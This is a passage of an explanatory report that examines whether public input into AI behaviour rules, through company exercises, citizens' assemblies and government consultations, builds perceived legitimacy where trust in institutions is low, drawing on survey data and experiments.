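# Does public input into AI rules build legitimacy in low-trust societies?

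## What legitimacy, trust and public input mean here

Public input into AI rules means asking members of the public what AI systems should do or refuse to do, and using the answers to write a law or the instructions that a company trains its systems to follow. Governments, AI companies and civil society groups have tried it. Some hope for better rules. Many also hope that people who had a say, or who know that people like them had a say, will regard the rules as rightful and go along with them. It is much less clear that this happens where people distrust whoever is asking.

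The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development surveyed France in the autumn of 2025 and found that 22% of adults trusted the national government, 23% thought that people like them had a say in what it does, and 33% expected it to be open about how it uses AI (OECD, 2026). Suppose that this government draws 150 citizens by lot and asks them to write rules for the AI systems that schools and benefit offices use. A distrustful person who reads about it could think that ordinary people are finally getting a hearing. The same person could also remember the Citizens' Convention for Climate, an earlier body of randomly selected French citizens. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) note in *Scaling Up?* that the government rejected 53% of that body's recommendations and watered down or otherwise changed another 37%.

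A company that invites the public to help write rules for its chatbot has a different problem, because nobody gave it public authority. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives the example of Meta, which set up a court-like Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. Such a board can make the company's use of its power more orderly, but it does not explain why the company should have that power.

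### Perceived and moral legitimacy

"Legitimacy" has two senses, which Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, calls prescriptive and descriptive. In the prescriptive sense, power is legitimate if people really do owe it obedience, and philosophers have tried to ground that duty in consent, in fairness and in the service that a government does its citizens. In the descriptive sense, power is legitimate if the people under it believe that it is. Nearly all the evidence on public input concerns this perceived legitimacy, the belief that a rule or decision has a rightful origin and deserves obedience. Abiri applies the descriptive sense to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent system could face a legitimacy crisis, because people also ask what right anyone had to set its objectives.

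People can see an institution as legitimate when that belief is not justified. *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies* (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026) compared 37 countries for the survey network Afrobarometer and found that trust in the electoral commission was highest in Tanzania, at 79%. Interviewers asked Tanzanians the question in August and September 2024. At the October 2025 election, the authorities jailed opposition leaders, amid reports of widespread manipulation and violence. So a rise in perceived legitimacy is not good in itself. A consultation staged for show might persuade people to accept a rule they have good reason to resist, and where officials routinely ignore the public, distrust may be justified.

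### What the studies measure

Studies of public input mostly measure one or more of four outcomes. Procedural fairness is how fair people think the decision process was, regardless of whether they like the result. Decision acceptance is how willing people say they are to accept the decision, usually measured among those who disagree with it. Compliance is whether people then follow the decision, for example by paying a tax it imposes. Trust in the institution is how people judge the body behind the decision, including everything else that body does. Germann and colleagues treat fairness and acceptance as the key elements of perceived legitimacy, and think that both can influence broader beliefs about the state.

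Perceived fairness, acceptance, perceived legitimacy and compliance do not necessarily rise and fall together. Someone can find a procedure fair and still reject its result on grounds of conscience. Acceptance can rise with no change in perceived fairness, because some people take a citizens' recommendation as a cue and change their minds about the policy itself. People also comply with rules they think are illegitimate if the fine is large enough.

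The motives are hard to tell apart even in a laboratory experiment that Engel describes. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it as tax, which went to charitable causes on a list of ten. A random draw picked the recipient by default, but participants could pay to switch to a system in which their own votes had some influence. The more influence a system gave them, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. The researchers also asked participants what they expected others to choose, and most correctly expected others to pick causes that they too found acceptable. Engel concludes that participants wanted influence largely to send the money where they wanted it to go, although their payments and honesty alone would look like strong support for having a say.

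Trust in an institution is probably the slowest of the four to respond. In Greece, trust in the national government fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, according to OECD figures reported by the news site ot.gr (2026). The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that over the same two years, users' satisfaction with the speed of administrative services and the competence of their staff rose by four percentage points. If better service did not raise trust, one consultation about AI is unlikely to, though it could still change how people judge the decision they were consulted on.

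The idea of compliance has to be adapted for AI behaviour rules, which set out what an AI system should do or refuse. These rules bind the systems and the companies behind them, so most citizens have nothing to obey. The public can, however, refuse to use the systems and withhold political support. According to Abiri, social media platforms faced the prospect of losing users and being regulated more tightly because of their legitimacy crisis.

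### Why losing matters: procedural fairness theory

The main reason to expect public input to build legitimacy comes from procedural fairness theory, which John Thibaut and Laurens Walker set out in the 1970s and Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed in the 1980s. Any collective decision leaves some people with a result they didn't want. An authority can punish or bribe them into complying, but that is expensive and sometimes wrong. According to the theory, people who judge the decision procedure fair feel a moral obligation to accept the result even if they dislike it, so the authority has less need to punish or bribe them. A parent who wanted schools to ban AI tutors will still be annoyed if the ministry allows them, but should accept the rule more readily if the ministry heard both sides than if it settled the matter privately with a vendor.

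Many experiments study only losers, the people who didn't get the decision they wanted, because winners tend to call the procedure fair and accept the decision however it was made. Germann and colleagues ran a scenario experiment in Ireland, a survey in which people read and judge randomly varied accounts of a decision. Each of the 1,309 participants stated a preference on a policy and then read that the decision had gone the other way.

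Voice, the chance to express one's view before an authority decides, is the part of fairness most directly relevant to public input. Researchers disagree about how much voice is worth without influence. People may value being heard for its own sake, but some work suggests that the benefit shrinks when nobody acts on what they said. A distrustful public seems likely to watch for such inaction. Accounts differ on whether distrust strengthens or undermines the effect of a fair procedure.

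Advocates of citizens' assemblies also apply the theory to the wider public, although it concerns people who experience a decision process. Engel, summing up research on why people obey the law, says the most important source of compliance is how the administration or the courts have treated a person or somebody close to them. An assembly of 150 includes roughly one French adult in 350,000. Everyone else at most hears about it. They have no voice in it and must judge its fairness second-hand, from a news item, perhaps through a government they do not believe.

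### Ways of asking the public

Forms of public input differ in who gets to speak, whether the speakers deliberate (that is, hear evidence and weigh reasons with people who disagree), and what the organisers receive at the end.

| Form | Who takes part | Do they deliberate? | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens' assembly | Randomly selected citizens, often 50 to 200 | Yes, usually over several weekends | Joint recommendations, on which members vote |
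| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often several hundred people | Yes, typically over one weekend | A measure of how opinions changed |
| Public consultation | Whoever chooses to answer | No | Separate comments, which officials summarise |
| Online vote on statements | Usually whoever opens the link, sometimes a recruited sample | Hardly: people vote on one another's statements | Counts of agreement, often with a map of opinion groups |

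Citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and deliberative polls are all mini-publics, which are groups of randomly selected citizens who hear evidence, deliberate and give a judgment. A citizens' jury is a smaller assembly. An assembly has to agree on a text, or at least vote on one. Participants in a deliberative poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin devised, do not have to agree. They fill in a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then fill in the same questionnaire again. The result is the shift between the two sets of answers.

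A consultation attracts people with a stake in the matter and organisations with staff to write submissions, so its comments can be expert without showing what most people think. In online votes on statements, for which Polis is the best-known software, participants submit short statements and mark other people's with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The software then groups people who voted similarly and identifies statements that win support across the groups. Many thousands of people can take part, but they never have to respond to one another's reasons.

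Almost all of these exercises are advisory, so a minister or company board decides what to do with the result. A recommendation is honoured if the decision-maker adopts it. Germann and colleagues point out a further uncertainty about mini-publics. Random selection gives everybody a chance of a seat, but the members formally represent nobody and cannot be voted out. Some people see the members as more like themselves than politicians are, but support for choosing decision-makers by lot is mixed in both Belgium and Northern Ireland.

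### How to read the size of an effect

In an experiment, the effect of a citizens' assembly is the difference between the average answers of two groups made alike by random assignment. For example, if people who read that parliament decided alone rate the procedure at 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and people who read that an assembly took part rate it at 5.0, the effect is half a point. That is 5% of the scale's range, but on a scale from 1 to 7, half a point would be about 8%.

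To compare studies with different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 2.5, half a point is 0.2 standard deviations. Assuming answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the assembly group would then give the higher rating about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. By a common rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Researchers could also correctly report that the same half point raises the share of people who answer 6 or more from roughly 34% to 42%, which sounds like a much larger effect.

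Trust is a moderator if it changes the size or direction of the assembly's effect. If a study splits its sample evenly into trusting and distrustful people, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups' effects is twice that for the overall effect. The study would need about four times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely as the overall effect.

### Political trust, social trust and where countries stand

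The OECD defines trust as the belief that a person or institution will meet one's expectations of good conduct. Political trust is trust in politicians, government and public institutions, while social trust is trust in other people, including strangers. A citizens' assembly depends on both because the wider public has to believe that the government will take the recommendations seriously and that 150 strangers will judge sensibly.

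In a survey conducted mostly in late 2025, the OECD asked people to rate their trust in the national government from 0 to 10. On average across 33 member countries, 40% answered 6 or more and 43% answered 4 or less. A majority trusted the government in only eight of them. Switzerland led with 62%, followed by Iceland with 59% and Norway with 57%, according to *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* (2026) by the Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit. The Partnership put the same question to Americans in the spring of 2026 and found that 27% trusted the government. Most of the OECD's national samples come from online panels with quotas for different groups, so a gap of two or three points between countries means little.

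Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) measured social trust by asking people in 25 countries whether most people can be trusted. The share who said yes was 83% in Sweden, 79% in the Netherlands, 31% in Nigeria, 20% in Kenya and 14% in Turkey. Latinobarómetro (2024), a survey of Latin America, is useful because it asks the same respondents about both kinds of trust.

| Country | Trust the national government | Say most people can be trusted | Source |
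| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | 50% | 73% | Partnership for Public Service; Pew Research Center |
| Mexico | 53% | 18% | Partnership for Public Service; Pew Research Center |
| United States | 27% | 55% | Partnership for Public Service; Pew Research Center |
| Greece | 24% | 45% | ot.gr; Pew Research Center |
| France | 22% | 44% | OECD; Pew Research Center |
| El Salvador | 66% | 16% | Latinobarómetro |
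| Mexico | 52% | 26% | Latinobarómetro |
| Brazil | 28% | 5% | Latinobarómetro |
| Peru | 8% | 10% | Latinobarómetro |

A low-trust society is a country or community where most people distrust public institutions, and often one another. In Peru, most people distrust both. In Greece, 64% report low or no trust in the government, but social trust is middling. El Salvador has a popular government but very little trust between strangers. Social trust figures are hard to compare across surveys because the question is worded differently. Latinobarómetro's alternative answer is that one can never be careful enough in dealing with others, and it finds that 5% of Brazilians trust other people, while Pew finds 22%. The two surveys also rank Brazil and Mexico in opposite orders.

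Trust also varies widely between institutions within one country. In France, 22% of people trust the government, 65% the police, 51% the civil service and 15% political parties. Afrobarometer's *Across Africa, public trust in key institutions and leaders is weakening* reports that in African surveys from 2021 to 2023, 66% trusted religious leaders and 37% trusted parliament. In the newer round that Malephane and colleagues analyse, trust in electoral commissions averages 38%, with 69% in Senegal, 31% in South Africa and 16% in Nigeria. People want a say whatever they think of the institutions that would have to grant it. In the same round, 77% want elected officials to do what voters demand, and 17% think that members of parliament often or always try to listen.

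Across OECD countries, people who feel that the political system gives them a say are 47 percentage points more likely to trust the government than people who do not, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). This gap does not show that giving people a say builds trust. People who already trust a government may be more willing to believe that it listens, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate that effect from the effect of being heard.

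The comparison is also between individuals, and being a distrustful person in a trusting society is different from living in a distrustful one. Someone who distrusts the government in Switzerland lives among people who mostly trust it, under institutions that mostly keep their promises, and may hear from neighbours that the assembly was serious. In Peru the neighbours are distrustful too, and so, very likely, are the journalists who cover the assembly and the citizens invited to join it. An experiment that finds a large effect among the distrustful minority of a well-governed country therefore does not show what would happen where most people are distrustful.

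## How the public has been asked about AI rules

Since 2023, AI companies, governments and universities have asked several thousand people how AI systems should behave. The organisers have usually published who took part and what they wanted, and sometimes what was done with the answers. They have hardly ever published whether anyone became more willing to accept the resulting rules, which is what a distrusted government or company would most want to know.

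### Company processes

In 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran an early and unusually well-documented experiment in public input with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic was already using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer answers that better fit a written list of principles. Its staff had compiled that list, the "constitution", from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment replaced the staff's list with one drawn from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes every step, including the many choices the researchers had to make themselves.

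A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, though not by race. The researchers turned away anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. Participants then voted on short statements using a version of the Polis software. The researchers supplied the first 21, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and participants had to vote on at least 30 before they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

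Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands they thought a constitution could not put into effect, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. Removing that demand was reasonable from an engineer's point of view, since the model had no way to report anything, but the person who wrote it may have thought of it as a demand on the company.

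To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used software to sort the participants into two groups by how they had voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. The cut-off was 0.723. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one would score about 0.67 (0.95 × 0.70) and fail, while one supported by 86% of each group would score 0.74 and pass. Overall support for the two statements would be about the same, because the larger group was nearly twice the size of the smaller. The formula stops a majority from imposing principles that a minority rejects, but it also leaves out most of the questions that divide people, which may be the ones a distrustful public most wants answered.

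The researchers went down the public's ranking of statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose this cut-off only to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Finally, they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

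The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it encouraged good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories tested and did as well on language and mathematics. People who chatted with both models noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

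Huang and colleagues were the first to show that a company can train a working model on rules from the public. They did not test whether Americans regarded those rules as more legitimate than the company's own, and they left it to later research to study how users perceive the two models. They also had no direct way to check whether either model obeyed its constitution.

Anthropic later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. By January 2026, this was the only principle from the thousand-person vote that the company had acknowledged including in the rules of the models it sells. That month it published a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which discusses whether to give a model clear rules or cultivate good values in it. Outside experts in fields including law, psychology and philosophy helped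 write it, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules for model behaviour as the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a new version in early 2025, says OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people because it wanted much broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published that August, reports results from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries including Mexico, Chile, Kenya, South Africa and India. Participants had to be able to read English, which excludes much of the population in Mexico or Chile.

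Each of these participants saw between 5 and 20 requests to an AI model. OpenAI had picked requests for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Participants ranked four possible responses to each request and explained their ranking, but they did not write rules or comment on the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models read the Model Spec and rank the same responses as the Spec seemed to require.

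People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI probably counted agreement on pairs of responses. If so, two random rankings would agree half the time, so 80% is well above chance but not close to unanimity. The figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI warns that a different model might read it differently. It also warns that the model it used had already been trained on human preference data, which may have raised the figure.

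The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned them into proposed changes to the Spec, and a reasoning model did the same in a separate procedure. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news item, reports that OpenAI clarified its rule on political content but declined to allow the more tailored political content that participants had wanted.

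OpenAI explains that participants judged single answers and may not have considered what could happen if a system tailored political persuasion to people on a large scale. That is a serious reason to refuse, but someone who distrusts the company may think OpenAI asked the public and then did what it thought best.

The public also had the least influence over the strongest rules. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, and the higher a rule ranks, the less likely OpenAI is to accept a change to it. The highest-ranking rules are limits that neither users nor developers can override, for example on help with causing catastrophic harm. Participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not correct a misreading. OpenAI says greater legitimacy was a key goal of the work but concedes that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough of it.

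In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment. It also says that any employee can propose a change, and that a group from different departments gives final approval.

Companies have also used deliberation. In 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, ran a deliberative poll with Meta on how AI chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Another round in 2024 covered India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. This is the only company process here to focus on countries outside the West, and social trust is low in some of them, including Nigeria and Turkey. These countries would be a good place to test whether people who distrust strangers also distrust the conclusions of a group of strangers, but that would require a separate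 survey of people who did not take part.

The Industry-Wide Forum, run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, extended the format to six companies at once: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. In November 2025, 503 people from nationally representative samples in the United States and India met online to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that civil society groups and academics, including some from Indian universities, checked the briefing materials for balance.

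Participants liked the idea of AI agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to those uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before it completed an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. The lab does not break these findings down by country, so they do not show whether Indians and Americans wanted the same safeguards.

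The forum produced no joint recommendations for companies to adopt or reject, so a company can say it learned from the discussion whatever it does next. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. That may well be true, but it commits Cohere to nothing new. Fishkin says involving the public in this way builds trust, but Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gives no figures for trust or acceptance. The lab planned a second forum with more companies for 2026.

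### Citizens' assemblies

Taiwan probably came closest to turning an assembly's answers into law. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on public discussions of AI in 2023. In early 2024 the ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, selected about 450 of the volunteers, and had them deliberate online for a day about using AI to deal with false and fraudulent content. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud act that requires large online platforms, among other things, to verify who pays for advertisements. Scam advertisements were already an urgent political problem, so it is hard to say how much the assembly contributed to the act. The act regulates platforms and advertisers but does not set rules for how AI models answer users.

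The AI Center at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly of November 2025 with the University of Geneva, without government backing. EPFL's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. A questionnaire about AI drew 734 responses, and 177 of the respondents said they were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then selected 40 members from the 177 by weighted draw.

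About 2.5% of the people invited ended up in the pool. The volunteers were more likely than questionnaire respondents overall to have a university-level education and less likely to place themselves on the political right. The weighted draw corrected some of this, but it could not correct for interest in public affairs. According to the report, the 40 members voted regularly and were strongly engaged in civic life. People who have given up on politics are unlikely to reply to such a letter, so an assembly can match the census quite well and still contain few of them.

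Respondents also said whom they trusted to develop and use AI responsibly. Universities and research institutes were highly trusted by 57%, Swiss public authorities by 42%, technology companies by 10%, and social media companies by barely 2%. A university was therefore the best-placed body to run such an assembly, and Switzerland had the highest trust in government of any country in the OECD's survey. A technology or social media company that copied the procedure would start with much less public trust.

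Over two weekends the members heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues and approved 20 proposals. They wanted a new federal office for AI, an independent audit body, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also asked for long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient.

At the end, 39 of the 40 members filled in a questionnaire. On scales that ran up to 11, they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 on average and their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4. On average, they also reported a more favourable view of AI than before. The ratings concern the fairness of the process and a text the members wrote themselves. They are weak evidence of whether members would accept a decision they disliked, which is what matters for legitimacy, because no authority had made a decision. No authority had promised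 to respond, either. As next steps, EPFL lists publicising the proposals and exploring how they could enter later debates.

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, made it clearer whom its assembly was advising. *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by the local public radio station KNKX, describes how the assembly came about. KNKX and the broadcaster Cascade PBS had used public records to show that city officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Two members of the county council, Nate Nehring and Jared Mead, then sponsored a resolution supporting a "civic assembly", the usual American name for a citizens' assembly, on how the county should use AI.

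To form a civic assembly on AI, organisers in Snohomish County wrote to thousands of residents and chose a group that matched the county's population from those who replied. They paid each member $500 and provided childcare. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says 40 residents began work in early May 2026. KNKX reports 29 members, so some may have dropped out over the three weekends.

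Several members had misgivings about the process. When they received the list of AI tools the county already used, which included licence plate readers and a system that suggests questions to emergency call operators, one asked why the assembly was meeting at all. Another, Hillary Moralez, said the county had made many decisions without input from residents. Some wanted to question the county staff they were writing policy for, but the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Jessica Rhodes complained that the facilitators kept steering the discussion away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote recommendations on the subject in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators added them as an appendix.

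None of this derailed the assembly, and the organisers had reasons for both decisions that members complained about. They limited the agenda partly to things the county controls, which makes it easier for the council to act on the result but can look like censorship to a suspicious member. They kept officials out of the room to guard against manipulation, though this can look like a lack of interest.

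The members voted anonymously on their phones, and 35 recommendations reached the 80% support needed to pass. Among other things, the members asked the county to disclose when staff use AI to answer residents' emails, to leave final decisions to humans, and to set up an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and never to replace a whole department received 79%, one vote short if all 29 members voted. The final report still lists it, along with several dozen other proposals that more than half of the members supported.

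Before the assembly met, *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald, said the council was expected to explain which recommendations it would and would not carry out, and why. Council members told KNKX they would take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law, which is not a binding promise. The assembly was due to present its report on July 8, and days later Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported that the council had recognised its work. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement of a November discussion with Nehring, Mead and an assembly member, mentions the 35 recommendations but no rule the county has adopted.

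At the end, some members doubted that the county would take them seriously, while others were hopeful. Theo Moriarty, a teacher and one of the hopeful members, told KNKX that assemblies like this one could help to form "a baseline of trust" in a country where few people trust government or corporations. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, the organisers arranged for FIDE North America, a group that advises on assembly design, to evaluate the process. The evaluation may show what the members thought of the process, but testing Moriarty's hope would require a survey of county residents who did not take part.

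### Open consultations

Governments hold public consultations far more often. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three on AI. Australia consulted on a discussion paper about responsible AI in 2023. In 2024, Colombia consulted on a roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI, and the United States consulted on AI models whose internal parameters anyone can download. The paper examines who responded, what the governments did to inform and reach people, and whether there was evidence that officials used the comments.

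The United States received 326 comments, about one for every million inhabitants. Individuals sent 74% of them, but Aaronson and Moreno think most respondents already had a stake in the subject. Officials had announced the consultation at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal. The request contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

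Colombia's consultation on its draft received 73 responses. The ministry published the draft two days before the consultation opened, kept the consultation open for just over a week, and did not attach the draft to its call for comments. One respondent had trouble finding the document. Academics sent 57.5% of the responses, and only one respondent counted as an individual member of the public.

Australia made more effort, accepting submissions for two months and holding a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 smaller roundtables. It received 510 submissions and published 447, of which 36% came from individuals. While the consultation was open, an official inquiry reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used automated calculations to claim money back from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more willing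 to comment. If so, distrust of officials can encourage participation as well as discourage it, at least after a scandal that gives people something specific to say.

The governments differed most in how they responded to the comments. An American official said in a speech that his agency had listened to concerns but did not say which, and the agency's report did not show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Moreno that it had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones, but the final text kept the structure and content of the draft and did not mark any changes. Australia published a response that linked public concerns to planned measures and cited individual submissions, and it set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards.

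Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments changed policy because of the comments and that none was truly responsive. On the published record, this conclusion seems fair for the United States and Colombia. It is too harsh on Australia, which by their own account acted on requests for specialised oversight, though only with a temporary body. They also compared only countries that publish the comments they receive, which left out governments that keep comments private, where outsiders could not check what officials did with them.

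Aaronson and Moreno also argue that consultations like these are unlikely to build trust or legitimacy. They infer this from how the governments behaved and did not survey anyone about it. The public does seem to expect little from consultations. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that on average 32% of people in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in one.

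### The Citizens' Track

A coalition of civil society groups and universities launched the Citizens' Track on July 7, 2026, to bring public deliberation into international AI governance. The launch took place alongside the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the UN event drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The great majority of participants represented a government or an organisation.

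Under the campaign's plan, local groups would hold community assemblies on AI, and the international bodies would create what Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls "docking points", fixed places in their procedures where they have to hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. This would address a weakness of the EPFL assembly, which finished its work with no institution waiting for the result. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups and academics, reports that participants at another Geneva event similarly complained that international forums on AI let people exchange views but fail to show how those views shape the outcome.

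Davies goes further, treating it as established that participation builds deep public legitimacy. MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026) likewise reports the campaign's argument that public participation can strengthen legitimacy. The processes in this section cannot support a claim as strong as Davies's, because their organisers did not measure legitimacy among the public. Davies also draws on climate governance, where there is more evidence and it goes back further.

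The Citizens' Track has not yet produced any answers from the public. Its website, Citizens' Track on AI, shows that in September 2026 the organisers were still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The Track's supporters include groups from India, Uganda and Latin America, so some of the assemblies may take place where trust in institutions is low.

### The processes compared

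The votes with which participants chose their own proposals do not count as acceptance in the table.

| Process | Who answered | What happened to the answers | Did anyone measure acceptance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | An experimental model; later one principle for Claude 3 | Not reported for participants or the wider public |
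| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Some changes adopted, others postponed or rejected | Not reported for either |
| Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | Companies received the findings; no commitments reported | Not reported for either |
| Taiwan, 2024 | About 450 randomly selected people | An anti-fraud law followed | Unclear for participants and the wider public |
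| EPFL, 2025 | 40 citizens, after a survey of 734 | No authority had promised a response | Participants rated fairness and their own report; wider public not reported |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 to 40 residents | Council recognised the work; no adopted rule reported | Evaluation planned, no results reported; wider public not reported |
| Consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia, 2023–24 | 326, 73 and 510 submissions | Little visible change, most in Australia | Not reported for either |
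| Citizens' Track, 2026 | Nobody yet | Assemblies still in preparation | Nothing to measure yet |

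## How a citizens' body affects people who did not take part

Evidence on how mini-publics affect the wider public comes from subjects other than AI, such as welfare, transport, refugee housing and climate policy. Most of it comes from scenario experiments in prosperous European democracies. The two most informative experiments reached different conclusions about whether a government that consults citizens and then ignores them ends up worse off than if it had never asked.

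### Taking part and hearing about it

Van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies in *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* and found that, in the short run, people who sit in a mini-public tend to learn, change their opinions and, for example, trust political institutions more. Researchers mostly surveyed participants just before and just after the event, so it is less clear how much these effects last. Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs pooled 100 studies and found that other participatory processes also seem to improve participants' political attitudes and knowledge, though not their confidence in their own political abilities. They warn that there are too few studies of these processes for firm conclusions.

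According to earlier research that Germann and colleagues summarise, trust can rise because participants come to feel that somebody takes their views seriously. That feeling can turn into disappointment. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Settles interviewed 25 Germans for *Trust Issues* who had taken part in citizens' assemblies and similar bodies. One participant was pleased to find the group's exact wording in the final document. The most consistent disappointment came later, when institutions did not say what they had done with the results. Another participant recalled that officials had gratefully received the recommendations and then done nothing, and concluded that "it was always just for show". Twenty-five interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that even participants' goodwill depends on institutions telling them what happened to their recommendations.

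The wider public gets much less out of a mini-public than participants do, and most people never hear about most of these bodies. In *Climate assemblies and the public*, Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2025) surveyed the British and Scottish publics about Climate Assembly UK and Scotland's Climate Assembly. Public awareness of both was low, even though they were national bodies that had attracted media coverage. People still broadly liked the idea of such assemblies, including some who were not worried about climate change. Germany has held about 300 citizens' assemblies by Settles's count, but more than 40% of respondents in one German survey had never heard of them. Only a third of those who had heard of them expected anything from them.

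Low awareness reduces any effect an assembly has on the wider public. If an assembly raises acceptance by half a point among people who read about it, and a third of the country does so, average acceptance across the country rises by less than 0.2 points. Experimenters avoid this problem by showing participants the news, so their results describe people who have heard of an assembly, usually a minority of the public.

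News of an assembly could still matter to people who did not take part. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, suggest two ways. People may see the members as like themselves, but with the subject studied, and so feel represented. They may also think that a government willing to pay for an assembly cares what citizens think. However, Brennan and Suiter, in *What Determines the Maxi-Public's Perceived Legitimacy of Citizens Assemblies?*, warn of a possible "legitimacy gap", because assemblies are unfamiliar, may not look fully representative and have little formal authority.

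A short text about an assembly may also do very little. Suiter, Saude and McNally (2025), in *Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy misperceptions*, tested this on 5,556 people in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland. They compared people who read about a fictitious climate assembly with people who read nothing, to see whether reading weakened the beliefs that climate policies do more harm than good and that technology will make them unnecessary. For most people, it made little difference. A version in which any member of the public could watch the proceedings and send in questions had slightly more effect than the others, and climate sceptics responded more to a version that stressed the members' diversity. Beliefs about climate policy are different from perceived legitimacy and probably harder to shift, because people have held them for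 years, whereas they form an opinion of a decision as they read about it.

### The Irish experiment

Ireland was a sensible place for Germann and colleagues to test perceived legitimacy directly. Around two thirds of Irish voters had heard of the citizens' assembly that met from 2016 to 2018, and about half could identify basic features such as random selection. Mini-publics had helped bring about same-sex marriage and legal abortion, but politicians had not acted on other proposals, such as fixed terms for parliament. An Irish reader could therefore believe a story in which the assembly's proposals were adopted or one in which they were not.

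The policy in the story was a universal basic income. The state would pay every adult €200 a week and €30 for each child, abolish most other welfare benefits and raise taxes to cover the cost. Participants first said whether they were for or against it. They then read a reminder of how a citizens' assembly works and were told that the proposal might go to one before parliament or a referendum decided on it.

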